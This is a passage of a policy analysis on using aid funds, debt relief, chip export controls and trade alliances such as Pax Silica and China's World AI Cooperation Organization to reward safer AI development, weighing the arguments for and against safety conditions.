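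Governments and philanthropies would supply most of the money, and development banks could add loans. Technology platforms could also agree to donate between 0.01% and 0.05% of the value of certain transactions, though they could stop at any time. To raise $1 billion, they would need $10 trillion of transactions at the lower rate or $2 trillion at the higher one. The report also suggests small contributions from cryptocurrency exchanges. One of its models is an airline ticket charge that has raised more than $2.5 billion for global health since 2006. At that pace, about $130 million a year, the fund would need more than 20 years to collect $3 billion.

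Some of the fund's payments would be ordinary grants for a plan and a budget, and others would be performance-based, a form of results-based finance. The Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria, which has paid out more than $65 billion since 2002, works this way. Its recipients design their own programmes, which an independent panel reviews. The report recommends both practices for AI.

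A creditor could also cancel part or all of a country's debt if the country invested the same amount in AI infrastructure, skills and institutions. A country that owed 100 and would have repaid it all could instead spend the 100 at home and keep whatever it bought. But a country in serious financial trouble might have repaid only 60. It would have to spend 100 to avoid repaying 60, so it would gain only if the investment was worth more than 40 to it. A creditor that cared about the conditions would cancel the debt in steps, because it would struggle to reinstate cancelled debt.

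AI development bonds would give the fund its money upfront. Donor governments would make binding pledges lasting perhaps 10 to 20 years, and investors would buy bonds backed by those pledges. Gavi, an international vaccine alliance, nearly doubled its funding this way in the scheme's first five years. Binding pledges would also reassure recipients that a change of government in a donor country wouldn't end the reward. The fund would still have to pay out the cash in stages to keep its leverage over recipients.

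Countries further along could use grants to reduce the risk for private investors in local AI companies. Countries might also receive some help in kind, such as training courses or computing credits.

### Whether the fund would reward safety

The United Nations report describes payment conditions based on AI capacity. Debt relief could be tied to milestones such as a minimum level of computing infrastructure, a set number of trained AI professionals, or a national AI strategy adopted by a deadline. For performance-based grants, the report mentions only AI capacity milestones. The fund's annual public report would cover changes in AI capability and use, and their effects on development.

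A ministry could open a small data centre, train 500 specialists, publish a strategy with half a page on safety, and collect its full grant for meeting those milestones. A neighbouring country might spend the same sum on a regulator that tests AI systems before hospitals buy them, and receive nothing for the testing.

The report mentions safety elsewhere. The minimum capacity would include baseline policy for "safe experimentation", and trained officials could write industry guidelines based on risk and human rights. Development bonds could encourage countries to set up effective governance frameworks, and help in kind would follow "shared normative commitments". But the report doesn't specify what those frameworks or commitments must contain, and no payment depends on a measured safety result. As drafted, the fund is therefore not an incentive for safer development, though it could help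 indirectly, because a government with no AI specialists can't regulate AI competently.

Donors could add a safety condition without redesigning the fund. They might hold back the last payment until a country had a working system for reporting AI accidents, or until its data centre operators checked who their customers were. A country would find it fairly easy to adopt such rules before it had an AI industry to object to them, and the rules could leave careless developers with fewer loosely regulated countries to choose from.

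The condition still wouldn't apply to the countries that build frontier AI, because tier 4 countries wouldn't receive grants. The sums are also far too small to influence them. If the fund divided $3 billion equally among the 92 countries that the UN classifies as vulnerable, each would get about $33 million. That is a lot of money for a poor country's technology ministry, but Belfield expected the data centre for a single frontier training run in 2030 to require hundreds of billions of dollars of investment.

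Private sponsors could also weaken a safety condition. The Secretary-General's report suggests that companies might provide services cheaply in exchange for access to new markets and talent. Tech Policy Press warned in response that technology companies must not be able to turn their contributions into political influence or privileged access of this kind. A company seeking customers in a recipient country might not want it to adopt strict licensing, so donors would be wise to keep sponsors out of decisions about the terms.

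### Funding and UN decisions since 2025

UN News' *From India, Guterres calls for $3 billion fund* (2026) reports that Guterres asked for $3 billion, the top of the original range, at the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026. The money would go towards skills, data, affordable computing power and "inclusive ecosystems", according to United Nations in India. In the same speech, he called for human oversight of AI and common safety measures, but discussed those measures as work for the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a new series of UN meetings.

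It is unclear whether any government has pledged money since. The fund does not seem to have existed by July 2026, when the South Centre's *SC Statement to 1st Global Dialogue on AI Governance July 2026* (2026) still called for it to be set up. The South Centre is an intergovernmental organisation of developing countries.

The General Assembly has so far created forums for science and discussion. In August 2025 it approved a resolution setting up an international scientific panel and the Global Dialogue, according to ITU. The United Nations' *Objective 5.9* page tracks the Assembly's request on financing. It lists only one milestone, the delivery of the Secretary-General's report, and marks it complete. The first Dialogue took place in Geneva in July 2026. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* reports that 163 countries sent delegations and that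 the need to narrow AI divides was a recurring theme.

A smaller part of the Secretary-General's plan has gone ahead. The day before the Dialogue, centres from 19 countries and organisations launched a UN-backed network for building AI capacity. They plan to develop training courses and widen access to open computing and data, according to Fudan University's *联合国支持的人工智能能力发展网络正式成立，中国这一中心牵头筹备* (2026), a Chinese-language announcement by one of the founding members. Governments can offer such in-kind help through their own universities without paying into a common fund.

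Political disagreement may delay the fund. In November 2026 a General Assembly committee approved a draft resolution on AI governance by 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions. The United States and the European Union objected to it, according to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026). Zambia abstained because poorer countries had no secured resources to participate meaningfully in the second Dialogue, a two-day meeting due in New York in May 2027. With that participation still unfunded, members are probably a long way from raising the fund's $3 billion.

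A safety condition might make American support even less likely. The White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the Security Council in September that international dialogue on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", the Center on International Cooperation reports. A UN fund that paid countries to adopt particular AI laws would come fairly close to what he warned against.

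### Sharing AI without spreading dangerous capabilities

The most serious objection to benefit sharing is that it could increase the danger it is supposed to reduce. Dennis and colleagues warn that it may give more people access to systems with dangerous capabilities and intensify the competition that makes AI development less safe. A country might pass a good licensing law, receive a powerful model as a reward, and then lose control of it to a criminal group. Sharing computing power carries a similar risk, since the chips that run a hospital's diagnostic system can also help train a harmful one.

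The danger depends heavily on what the country receives. If a supplier hands over a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, the recipient can copy the model, remove its safeguards and keep it for good. With hosted access, the model stays on the supplier's computers and users only send it requests. The supplier can refuse some requests, watch for suspicious patterns and close an account. Hosted computing power allows similar control, because a cloud company can limit the size of a customer's training run.

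Hosted access is also a better incentive than a shipment of chips. As with market access, V (the value still to come) stays high for as long as the country expects to use the service.

Suppliers could also divide access into tiers. Every country might get tutoring, translation and basic medical tools. A country whose regulator checked data-centre customers and investigated accidents might also get stronger models and more computing time. Only laboratories that had passed a security review could use features for designing proteins. A government that neglected its duties would drop one tier. Suppliers would rarely take a step as drastic as cutting off a whole country's schools and clinics, so a smaller penalty might be more believable. That would raise w, the chance that a cheat loses something.

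None of this removes the danger entirely. Users can trick a hosted model into giving harmful help, and a developer can train a rival model on its answers. Thieves may also steal the weights. The research organisation RAND defines five security levels, and a company at the third could probably stop cybercrime gangs and disloyal employees. Belfield reported in 2024 that no AI company had reached that level. But thieves can attack a supplier whether or not it serves poor countries, so the risk of theft is a stronger argument for better security than for refusing to share.

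Dennis and colleagues suggest that donors could start immediately with low-risk options, such as basic digital infrastructure and AI applications for development goals. A faster internet connection or a tool for spotting crop disease does very little to help anyone cause a catastrophe. Donors could offer these without settling the harder question of who should have the strongest models.

Recipients have their own reasons to dislike hosted access. A health ministry may not want to send patients' records to servers abroad, and every user depends on a foreign company's prices and on the goodwill of that company's government. A country might value computing power at 10 if it owned the chips, but at only 6 if the supplier could switch them off. The supplier's control makes the reward safer to give and easier to withdraw, but less attractive to recipients.

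The supplier's control may also weaken as a country becomes able to build more powerful AI systems. The United Nations report recommends that the least-equipped countries have a small amount of local computing power, supplemented by cloud services. According to the report, countries would move towards their own computing infrastructure as they advance, which would give them more autonomy. A donor using hosted access would therefore have the most influence while a country could do little with AI.

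## The case for trading chips and models for political alignment

The United States already attaches conditions to its exports of advanced AI. Most concern who else might get the technology, and very few concern whether an AI system is safe. But a government that wanted to reward careful development could use the same licences and agreements.

### The argument for favouring partners

American officials make a commercial argument and a security argument. William Kimmitt, the under secretary of commerce for international trade, said in March 2026 that continued American leadership in AI depended on exporting it to allies (U.S. Department of Commerce, *Department of Commerce Announces New American AI Exports Program Phase*, 2026). In another Commerce Department statement, he invited companies to supply "trusted partners" so that the next generation of AI infrastructure would be built on American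 technology, "standards, and values".

A country that has built its banks and ministries around one supplier's chips and models won't switch easily, so whoever sells first gains lasting influence. If the United States refuses to sell, China may sell its own instead. But if the United States sells to everyone, some of the chips may end up in Chinese laboratories. Selling only to countries that promise to guard the technology is meant to avoid both outcomes.

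Jacob Helberg, the under secretary of state for economic affairs, thinks existing international forums are the wrong place to arrange this. He told the Financial Times that no grouping was "purpose-built to manage the AI economy", according to Brussels Report's *EU joins US-led Pax Silica initiative* (2026). He also objected to the UN's Global Digital Compact because he expects its emphasis on "digital sovereignty" to make countries pay for the same infrastructure many times over.

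Some writers think the partners would benefit too. Leicht's *Forging a Pax Silica* argues that middle powers should never have been content to rely on American goodwill as they entered a technological revolution, and that a bargain over the chip supply chain could be more dependable. The Netherlands, for example, has bargaining power because the Dutch company ASML makes machines that the semiconductor industry can't do without.

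This is partly an argument about safety, since a hostile army with stolen AI could do a lot of harm. However, access would depend on a country's loyalties, so a neutral country with excellent regulators might be refused chips and models that a close ally with a reckless AI company would get.

### From country tiers to separate deals

The Biden administration made the most systematic attempt in January 2025, with its Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion rule. Eighteen close allies could buy advanced chips almost freely, while China, Russia and other countries under American arms embargoes could buy practically none. Every other country went into a middle tier, with a basic allowance of roughly 50,000 advanced chips through 2027. A government in that tier could double its allowance by aligning its export controls, clean energy policy and technology security with Washington's, but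 a law requiring developers to test their models would not get it more chips. Companies could get more chips if their data centres met strict security standards.

In May 2025, two days before companies had to comply with most of the rule, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind it and would not enforce it in the meantime. The administration complained, among other things, that the tiers had insulted dozens of friendly countries. The United Arab Emirates, India and Singapore had objected to the idea that they must stay at least a generation behind the frontier, according to the Atlantic Council's *Three elements Trump’s ‘Pax Silica’ needs to succeed*.

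Separate deals replaced the tiers. Later that May the United States and the UAE announced a huge AI campus in Abu Dhabi. The UAE promised stronger protection against the diversion of American technology, and said it would finance data centres in the United States at least as large as those in the UAE. In November 2025 the Commerce Department authorised two companies, G42 in the UAE and Humain in Saudi Arabia, each to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips. The companies had to meet security and reporting requirements, and the department would monitor their compliance. The announcement mentioned no requirement to test AI models.

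American trade agreements included similar terms. In October 2025, Malaysia signed an agreement to cooperate with American export controls and stop its companies from undermining them, in return for lower tariffs than it had faced that spring. In February 2026, the US Supreme Court struck down the emergency tariffs that had led many countries to negotiate, so partners now have less reason to keep these promises.

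A technology deal between the United States and Britain in September 2025 came closer to addressing safety. It included joint work by the two countries' AI institutes on measuring what the most advanced models can do. But the deal depended on progress in wider trade talks, and Reuters reported in December 2025 that the United States, unhappy with those talks, had paused the deal. The safety work had become leverage in a dispute over other issues, including food standards.

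Export controls on chips remain in force, and the Commerce Department tightened them in November 2026. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, reports that a new rule restricts sales to third-party data centres in countries under arms embargoes and requires licences for five more countries. Dille (2026), in *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*, describes the rule as the first policy response to a scandal involving Jensen Huang, who had by then left as Nvidia's chief executive.

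The government can also cut off access to models. Lawfare, in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026), reports that the Commerce Department used export controls on 12 June 2026 to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models. The models became available again on 1 July. Digital Watch's *Who gets to pull the plug on frontier AI?* (2026) concluded that access to powerful AI was becoming a governance decision. The episode showed that a supplier can withdraw hosted models almost at once, which makes the threat of losing them believable. It also gave foreign customers a reason to keep a substitute ready.

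### The American AI Exports Program

The American AI Exports Program, which President Trump created in 2025, promotes complete packages of AI technology to foreign buyers. The International Trade Administration's *American AI Exports Program; Call for Proposals for Pre-Set Consortia* (2026) requires a group of companies to have an American leader and to offer chips and cloud services, data systems, models, cybersecurity and applications such as software for hospitals or farms.

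Most of the tests concern ownership and origin. Normally, at least 51% of the hardware's value should come from the United States, and American owners should hold at least 51% of the entity that owns the model. A group can't include members, subcontractors or local partners from "countries of concern", or use an open-weight model from a developer there. In exceptional cases, a foreign company may supply the hardware or the models for a package sold in its own country.

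The Commerce Secretary approves packages after consulting other departments, and uses no fixed scoring formula. An approved group may get introductions to foreign officials, faster review of its export licence applications and help finding government finance, though the Commerce Department guarantees none of these.

Companies submitted 78 applications by the deadline, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion, Next Steps* (2026). Stan's *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia* (2026) reports that the department chose 33 groups in November and had by then renamed AI "Super Intelligence", or SI, in the program's title. Applications for specific foreign deals were due to open on 30 November, according to Sina's *美国启动AI出口计划 邀请企业提交海外销售方案* (2026).

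Nearly all of these conditions apply to the seller. A buying country doesn't have to pass any AI law, and the program's only detailed standards for the AI systems concern privacy and cybersecurity. Good cybersecurity reduces the serious danger of a powerful model being stolen, but it doesn't stop a model from behaving dangerously while its rightful owner is using it.

The program also favours markets where American diplomacy could persuade a buyer to choose American technology over a rival's. That makes sense for winning sales, but a buyer with two offers can refuse almost any condition it dislikes. Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026), in *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program*, have the opposite worry, that the program will approve deals companies would have made anyway. They want the government to use it as economic statecraft instead.

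### Pax Silica and the San Francisco Declaration

Pax Silica is an American-led group of countries that cooperate on the supply chain for AI, from mines to data centres. The Elcano Royal Institute's *Pax Silica* describes the group's aim as setting "a political and material perimeter". The group began in December 2025 with seven signatories and had 25 by August 2026, according to ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica’s Evolution* (2026).

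NE Global's *U.S. launches “Pax Silica” initiative to unleash AI potential* reproduces the founding declaration, in which signatories say they "will endeavor to provide access to trusted partners to the full stack" of AI technology. In return, they intend to protect sensitive technology from countries of concern, cooperate on screening investments and use only networks and data centres free from those countries' control. They call trustworthy systems "essential", but don't explain what makes a system trustworthy or promise to regulate AI. The Atlantic Council adds that signatories will get "concierge" service, but thinks the group could be tied more closely to the exports program.

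Ten of the governments went further and signed the San Francisco Declaration on the Secure Foundations of Enduring Prosperity on 15 November 2026, shortly before a meeting between President Trump and Xi Jinping. Early accounts named the United States and eight partners: Australia, Britain, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, South Korea and the UAE. The State Department's list also includes Singapore, according to Times of Oman's *US, India and 8 other nations sign San Francisco Declaration* (2026). The inner group therefore now includes the UAE, India and Singapore, which had objected to the middle tier.

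The declaration covers sensitive technology, including software, materials and know-how, whose theft or transfer could give a hostile power a military, intelligence or economic advantage. It also covers critical infrastructure, such as ports, energy networks and communications systems. *미국, 中 견제용 'AI 공급망 보호' 협정 동맹국들과 체결* (박, 2026), a Korean summary of the Financial Times' report, quotes Helberg calling the accord historic because the partners had agreed to treat protecting these assets as a shared responsibility.

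The signatories proposed five working groups. Four would cover innovation policy, AI adoption, supply chains and secure industrial hubs, and the fifth would cover "SI security and resilience". Given the rest of the text, that phrase probably means protecting AI from outsiders, though it is broad enough to include more.

Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) points out that the declaration leaves open how it will be implemented. The State Department announced in March that it intended to provide $250 million for a Pax Silica fund, but Bureaucracy Times could not determine how much Congress had approved or the department had spent. A separate project, worth up to $50 million, would start in Panama with a system for verifying cargo, and shipments that qualified would clear customs faster. Faster clearance would be a conditional trade benefit, but it would reward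 trustworthy shipments rather than safe AI systems.

The terms of the American arrangements compare as follows.

| Arrangement | Offered | Demanded | Who checks | Terms on AI safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion rule (January 2025, withdrawn May 2025) | Chip allowances by tier | Secure data centres, aligned export controls | US Commerce Department | Protection of model weights, but no testing |
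| Gulf chip approvals (November 2025) | Up to 35,000 GB300 equivalents per company | Security, reporting and, from the UAE, investment | US Commerce Department | None announced |
| Malaysian trade agreement (signed October 2025) | Lower tariffs | Cooperation with US export controls | US government | None |
| British technology deal (September 2025, paused that December) | Joint research and investment | Progress in trade talks | Both governments | Joint work on measuring models |
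| AI Exports Program (open) | Promotion, faster licence review, finance referrals | American content and control, no suppliers from countries of concern | US Commerce Department with others | Cybersecurity only |
| Pax Silica (active) | Access to AI technology | Protection from countries of concern | Nobody named | "Trustworthy systems", undefined |
| San Francisco Declaration (November 2026) | Joint work on technology and supply chains | Shared protection of technology and infrastructure | Working groups proposed | A group on "security and resilience" |

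At the second Pax Silica summit in June 2026, governments signed the *Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership*, which does address how countries regulate AI. ITIF counts 35 signatories. The text, published by Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, supports "pro-innovation regulation" and a "pro-growth regulatory environment". MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026) summarises this as a commitment to pro-growth policies over strict regulation. Bahrain signed without being a member of Pax Silica, according to Middle East AI News' *Bahrain, Qatar and UAE sign Pax Silica Summit joint statement*, so a government can support this approach to regulation first and perhaps join Pax Silica later.

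MLex's summary is slightly stronger than the text. The governments wrote that they "support" and "aim to" do these things, and that they want to see "secure and trusted" AI systems deployed. A country could require licences for its few largest training runs and still claim to have kept its commitments. Even so, this is the only one of the American-led arrangements that sets a direction for partners' AI laws, which is towards lighter rules.

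### China's rival offer

On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to set up the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO). The founding members include China, Indonesia, Laos, Pakistan and Russia, according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). The Next Web's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* also lists Brazil, Serbia, Cuba and others.

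When the Chinese premier, Li Qiang, presented the plan for the World AI Cooperation Organization in 2025, he warned developing countries of an AI "monopoly". Outlook Business' *What's 'World AI Cooperation Organization' Launched by China to Counter Western Dominance* lists training, research partnerships and shared open-source models among the benefits. Mills (2026) finds in *UN Pushes AI Governance as China Courts Developing Nations* that the organisation emphasises technology transfer and development more than safety and rights.

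It is less clear what members owe. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) describes an independent organisation that follows the purposes of the UN Charter and supports extensive consultation, which doesn't commit members to much. PolicyCN's *World AI Cooperation Organisation established in Shanghai* describes it as open to all sovereign states, so a country presumably doesn't have to pass a review of its AI laws to join. China may still expect diplomatic support in return, as large donors usually do.

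Chinese state media contrast this openness with the American approach. Science and Technology Daily's *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026) calls the ten signatories "an exclusive small circle" that is blockading the AI supply chain.

But countries don't always have to choose a side. According to techieray (2026), in *Ctrl+AI+Reg*, Kazakhstan joined Pax Silica in June and became a founding member of WAICO three weeks later. If more countries can benefit from both, neither side will find it easy to demand much in exchange for membership.

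### How much leverage chips give

A seller's power to set terms depends on what a buyer could get elsewhere. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (November 2026), by the research group Epoch AI, reports that Huawei's site in Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest AI data centres, has only about 7% of the computing capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest in the world. China has plenty of energy, but Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia, and Huawei's best chips use more power for the same work.

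The estimate compares single sites and doesn't measure how many chips China could export. But China is so short of chips at home that it is unlikely to have hundreds of thousands to spare for Abu Dhabi. While that gap lasts, anyone planning a very large data centre has to deal with American suppliers.

Most countries want something much smaller. Mills quotes Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's technology envoy, as saying researchers and developers in all of Africa have access to fewer than 1,000 AI processors. A gift of 1,000 chips would at least double that supply, and China could easily afford it. Open-source models cost even less to share.

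The conditions a country will accept depend on how much more it values the American offer than the Chinese one. Suppose a Gulf government values an American data centre at 20 and the best Chinese substitute at 4. It would accept American conditions that lowered the data centre's value to it by up to 16. A poorer country that mostly wants a translation system and some training might value the American offer at 6 and the Chinese one at 5. It would choose the Chinese offer if American conditions lowered the value of the American one by more than 1.

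*The Window Before the Workarounds* (2026), a student essay by Charlie Andrade published by China Focus, draws a similar test from the political scientist William Norris. Economic pressure works when the target needs the trade more than the state applying the pressure does, when the target can't easily buy elsewhere, and when the demand is small compared with the harm the pressure would cause. A big Gulf project meets the second condition today, but it may only partly meet the first because the United States wants Gulf investment. A duty to report AI accidents would easily meet the third, while a demand to give up frontier AI might not.

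China itself fails the test. Andrade notes that China controls roughly 70% of the world's rare earth supply and can therefore retaliate. He also argues that American export controls made China more determined to make its own chips. Since the United States mostly uses chips to exclude China, it would have to negotiate with China directly for any restraint.

Chip leverage is strongest over a few rich countries with large AI ambitions, which are also the countries most likely, outside the United States and China, to host dangerous training runs. Chips are much less useful for stopping every small country from becoming a refuge for careless developers.

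### Whether these channels could carry safety terms

The practical argument for using these channels is that the administrative process already exists. The Commerce Department reviews licences, asks sellers how they will secure a system and monitors large foreign data centres. It could add a requirement to report serious accidents, or to let a government institute test the largest models trained on the exported chips. This would not require a new treaty or international agency.

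Some of the security terms would help with safety directly. A data centre operator that checks its customers to keep out Chinese front companies will also know who is training a very large model. A company that protects a model's weights from spies also protects them from criminals. Once buyers have accepted inspectors for one purpose, adding a second purpose is easier.

Safety terms would also fit existing American interests if Congress passed one of the bills that would let the government block dangerous models. American developers would then complain about foreign competitors that face no such rules, and the government would have a commercial reason to attach the same rules to chip exports.

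However, competition between suppliers can weaken the conditions they can impose. In the Gulf example, the United States has 16 units of bargaining power for all its demands combined. If protection against diversion burdens the buyer by 6 units and promised investment by 8, only 2 are left for safety. If China then improves its offer from 4 to 7, the total falls to 13, which is less than the 14 needed for diversion and investment alone. The United States would have to give something up, and it would be unlikely to start with protection against diversion.

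The record so far only partly fits this prediction. The United States dropped the tiers after its partners objected, and the exports program targets contested markets. But the United States withdrew the diffusion rule more than a year before WAICO existed and has since tightened chip controls, so competition hasn't made it give up the conditions it cares about most.

Safety conditions are missing mainly because the present administration doesn't want them. Michael Kratsios of the White House said in New Delhi in February 2026, "We totally reject global governance of AI," according to Boston Global Forum's *Michael Kratsios at India AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026). A later administration could disagree and keep the licensing staff but change what they ask for.

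Partners have also kept some freedom to regulate. Before the European Union joined Pax Silica, an essay published by the Washington International Trade Association argued that Pax Silica presupposed a permissive approach to frontier AI, which clashed with the EU's AI Act. The European Commission's *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026) records that the EU signed in June 2026. The EU did not have to repeal the act first. A market as large as Europe's can join on its own terms, but a small country that needs the chips more may find it safer to delay a strict AI law until they arrive.

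## The case against attaching safety conditions to trade and aid

Most objections to safety conditions come from companies that sell AI abroad and governments that want to receive it, both of which would have to follow the conditions. Another objection comes from people who want strict rules on dangerous AI but think trade and aid conditions would not reach the countries that matter most.

### Fragmented markets and protectionism

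An AI model is expensive to build and cheap to copy, so its developer needs to sell the same product in many countries. CCIA's *Rules of the Road* (2023), a statement of trade principles from the Computer & Communications Industry Association, an American lobby group, bases its argument on this. If every country sets its own conditions, the developer must adapt and test the product for each one or stay out. Customers lose too, because a bank operating in thirty countries may decide that an AI system isn't worth buying if it's available in only twelve.

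CCIA expects small companies to struggle most with inconsistent rules. Suppose each country requires its own approval, which costs $2 million. A large developer that expects to earn $40 million in a country will pay for approval, while a small one that expects to earn $1.5 million will not enter that market. A rule written to restrain the largest developers could therefore leave them with fewer competitors.

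Safety rules can also easily disguise protectionism, since a foreign company can rarely prove that its system is safe enough. CCIA objected to draft EU rules that put extra obligations on models trained with a lot of computing power or data, warning that such distinctions could "serve as a proxy for nationality". A government could set the threshold just above the size of its national champion's largest model, so that the obligations fall only on foreign models even though the rule doesn't mention nationality.

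Industrial interests can change a government's view of safety. France had proposed extending the EU's AI Act to general-purpose models, but about 18 months later, in late 2023, it joined Germany and Italy in opposing binding rules for them. Kraus (2025), in *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety*, links the reversal to the rise of Mistral, a French AI company. One of Mistral's co-founders, a former French digital minister, had warned that the act could kill the company. Similar interests could just as easily lead a government to support a safety rule because it burdened a foreign company.

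The US government makes a similar complaint about foreign regulation. Kraus reports that President Trump issued an order in February 2025 describing plans for tariffs and other measures against foreign actions that harm American companies, such as digital services taxes. The government's AI testing institute must also guard against "burdensome and unnecessary" foreign regulation of American technology. Trump still warned that regulation could hamper innovation when he met Xi Jinping in Shenzhen in November 2026, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

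The administration's threat of tariffs against countries with strict digital rules isn't really a defense of open trade, however. It makes market access depend on those countries' domestic laws, much as a safety certificate would, although the administration wants the laws to be lighter.

The best reply to CCIA is that a common condition could make markets less fragmented. If 20 countries each require a test that costs 1 unit, a developer pays 20 units to sell in all of them. If they all accept one tougher test that costs 4 units, the developer pays only 4. CCIA prefers international standards to national ones, accepts thorough testing and certification, and notes that trade agreements leave room for justified restrictions. But the saving disappears if governments adopt the common test and also keep their own tests, because the developer then pays 24 units.

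Some evidence also counts against the worry about nationality. South Korea's AI law, a Chinese technical framework and a draft bill in the US Congress all use a threshold of roughly 10^26 training operations, according to *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* (2026), a Forbes essay republished by the Geneva Centre for Security Policy. Three countries with competing industries are unlikely to have chosen similar numbers to favour their own companies. Even so, few companies outside the United States and China could afford a training run that large, so the burden would fall mainly on those two countries. CCIA also wants thresholds to reflect demonstrable risks in specific uses, which is difficult for a model that people can use for almost anything.

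### Developing countries' demand for a say

Many developing countries object to receiving rules from abroad. At a UN Security Council session in September 2026, the foreign minister of the Democratic Republic of Congo, Thérèse Kayikwamba Wagner, said that developing countries "cannot be reduced to the role of mere users" of other countries' technology and should not simply receive standards they had too little part in creating, according to Dunya News' *Developing nations demand greater say in AI governance* (2026). Bangladesh's foreign minister, Khalilur Rahman, who chaired the debate, asked who designs AI, who benefits from it, who bears its risks and who is accountable for harm.

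Similar concerns had come up in July at the first UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance. According to CADE, the co-chairs' summary emphasised the need to move beyond access to AI and build countries' capacity to develop, shape and govern it. A scheme that offers a foreign-hosted model in return for a licensing law fits poorly with that aim, because the recipient might have no say in what the law required and would still be unable to build such a model itself.

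The countries that would face these conditions have also done little to create the danger. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites research that found public cloud regions in only 39 countries, and regions with the graphics chips used for AI in only 30. The United States and China had 49 regions with such chips, almost as many as the 52 in the rest of the world. A government with no such region in its country could reasonably ask why its health service should wait for a certificate while American and Chinese laboratories continue developing AI.

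Delaying AI to meet safety conditions could be expensive. Dunya News cites an International Monetary Fund estimate that AI could add about 4% to Sub-Saharan Africa's economy over ten years in the right circumstances. If the gain came evenly, a country that started two years late would be about 0.8% poorer than it could have been until it caught up. This assumes the condition delays all of the country's AI, while most conditions would delay only some of it. A finance minister might still think the loss a lot to pay for reducing a risk that comes mainly from laboratories abroad.

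Resentment could also weaken safety cooperation. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2025), a report for the Beijing-based World Internet Conference, criticises export controls and "technological blockades" as zero-sum thinking that leaves countries less able and less willing to cooperate on safety. It calls for a system centred on the UN. China has an interest in that criticism because the controls are aimed at it. Still, governments that dislike Western terms now have an alternative in the World AI Cooperation Organization.

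Supporters of conditions can answer that countries may object only to who writes them. Wagner's complaint was about participation, so a standard that developing countries helped write might be acceptable. The co-chairs' summary also notes calls for investment in institutions, and a country needs trained inspectors both to govern its own AI and to satisfy a donor. A fund could first pay for the inspectors without conditions, then make later payments depend on whether they were doing their job.

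Sharing control over the terms would be harder. If recipients held most of the votes, they could weaken a condition until it placed no burden on them. If donors held most of the votes, recipients would have little influence. Giving each side a veto would slow decisions. And unless the leading AI countries accepted the same rules, other countries would still have to undergo inspections that the most dangerous developers avoided.

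### When refusing access makes AI less safe

A safety condition can only influence buyers if the supplier sometimes refuses those who don't meet it. Gomes, an adviser to the government of Brazil's Federal District, argues that refusals can make AI more dangerous. People who can't get a model through an official channel may use one informally, depend more on foreign cloud services or turn to suppliers outside Western regulation. AI use then moves away from places where someone could audit it.

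Gomes is mainly concerned with open-weight models, which anyone can download, adapt and run. If a supplier refused to supply a country because it had no licensing law, the country could run a small open-weight model on ordinary servers, where the supplier would have no control over its use.

Suppose 100 organisations in a country want a powerful model. If the supplier refuses them all, 60 give up and 40 find a model that nobody monitors. If the supplier offers monitored access, 95 accept and 5 still use an unmonitored model. If a monitored user poses a risk of 1 and an unmonitored user a risk of r, refusal creates a total risk of 40r and monitored access creates 95 + 5r. Refusal is therefore more dangerous when r is above about 2.7. If only 10 organisations found an unmonitored model after a refusal, r would have to exceed 19 for refusal to be more dangerous. The argument therefore depends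 heavily on how many organisations give up after a refusal.

The evidence on that is weak. Gomes cites a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips between October 2024 and May 2025. At about $30,000 a chip, that is roughly 5,000 chips, while two Gulf companies later got permission to buy 35,000 newer chips each. The case proves that some buyers evade controls, but doesn't show how many others went without. Gomes also cites a survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders, 69% of whom knew or suspected that employees were using prohibited AI tools. But ignoring an employer's computer policy is much easier than finding a substitute for a frontier model, and countries without powerful chips can usually run only smaller open-weight models.

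Gomes objects to restriction without a supervised alternative. He expects monitored cloud services with subsidised access to keep more activity where auditors can see it, although some users would still leave. His position is reasonably compatible with a scheme that moves a country down to a weaker hosted model, but not with one that cuts it off completely. Gomes would go further and distribute models widely, with safeguards built into the chips that run them, but the many older chips already in use would make that difficult.

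### Rewards that miss the leaders

Even if every smaller country accepted good safety rules, the United States and China could keep building the most dangerous systems. No fund of the size now under discussion could pay them to stop, and other countries would struggle to shut them out of markets. People mainly worried about a catastrophe may therefore see a global certificate or fund as a distraction from an agreement between the United States and China, which would matter most.

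Chips may not give the United States much leverage over China either. Nvidia's H200 is the most advanced chip that China can buy under licence. But the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said in November that China had ordered few of them because it was trying to build its own, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). If China doesn't want the chips now, it is unlikely to accept safety terms to get them. However, Bessent also thought Chinese chipmakers were probably many years behind, so China might be more tempted by Nvidia's newest chips.

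The alternative is for the US and Chinese governments to negotiate directly, and they talked more about AI in 2026. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reports that their negotiators discussed it during trade consultations in September. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) reports that at a summit in Washington that month, the two countries agreed to hold a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with a round in November, and to set up a communication channel for AI-related incidents.

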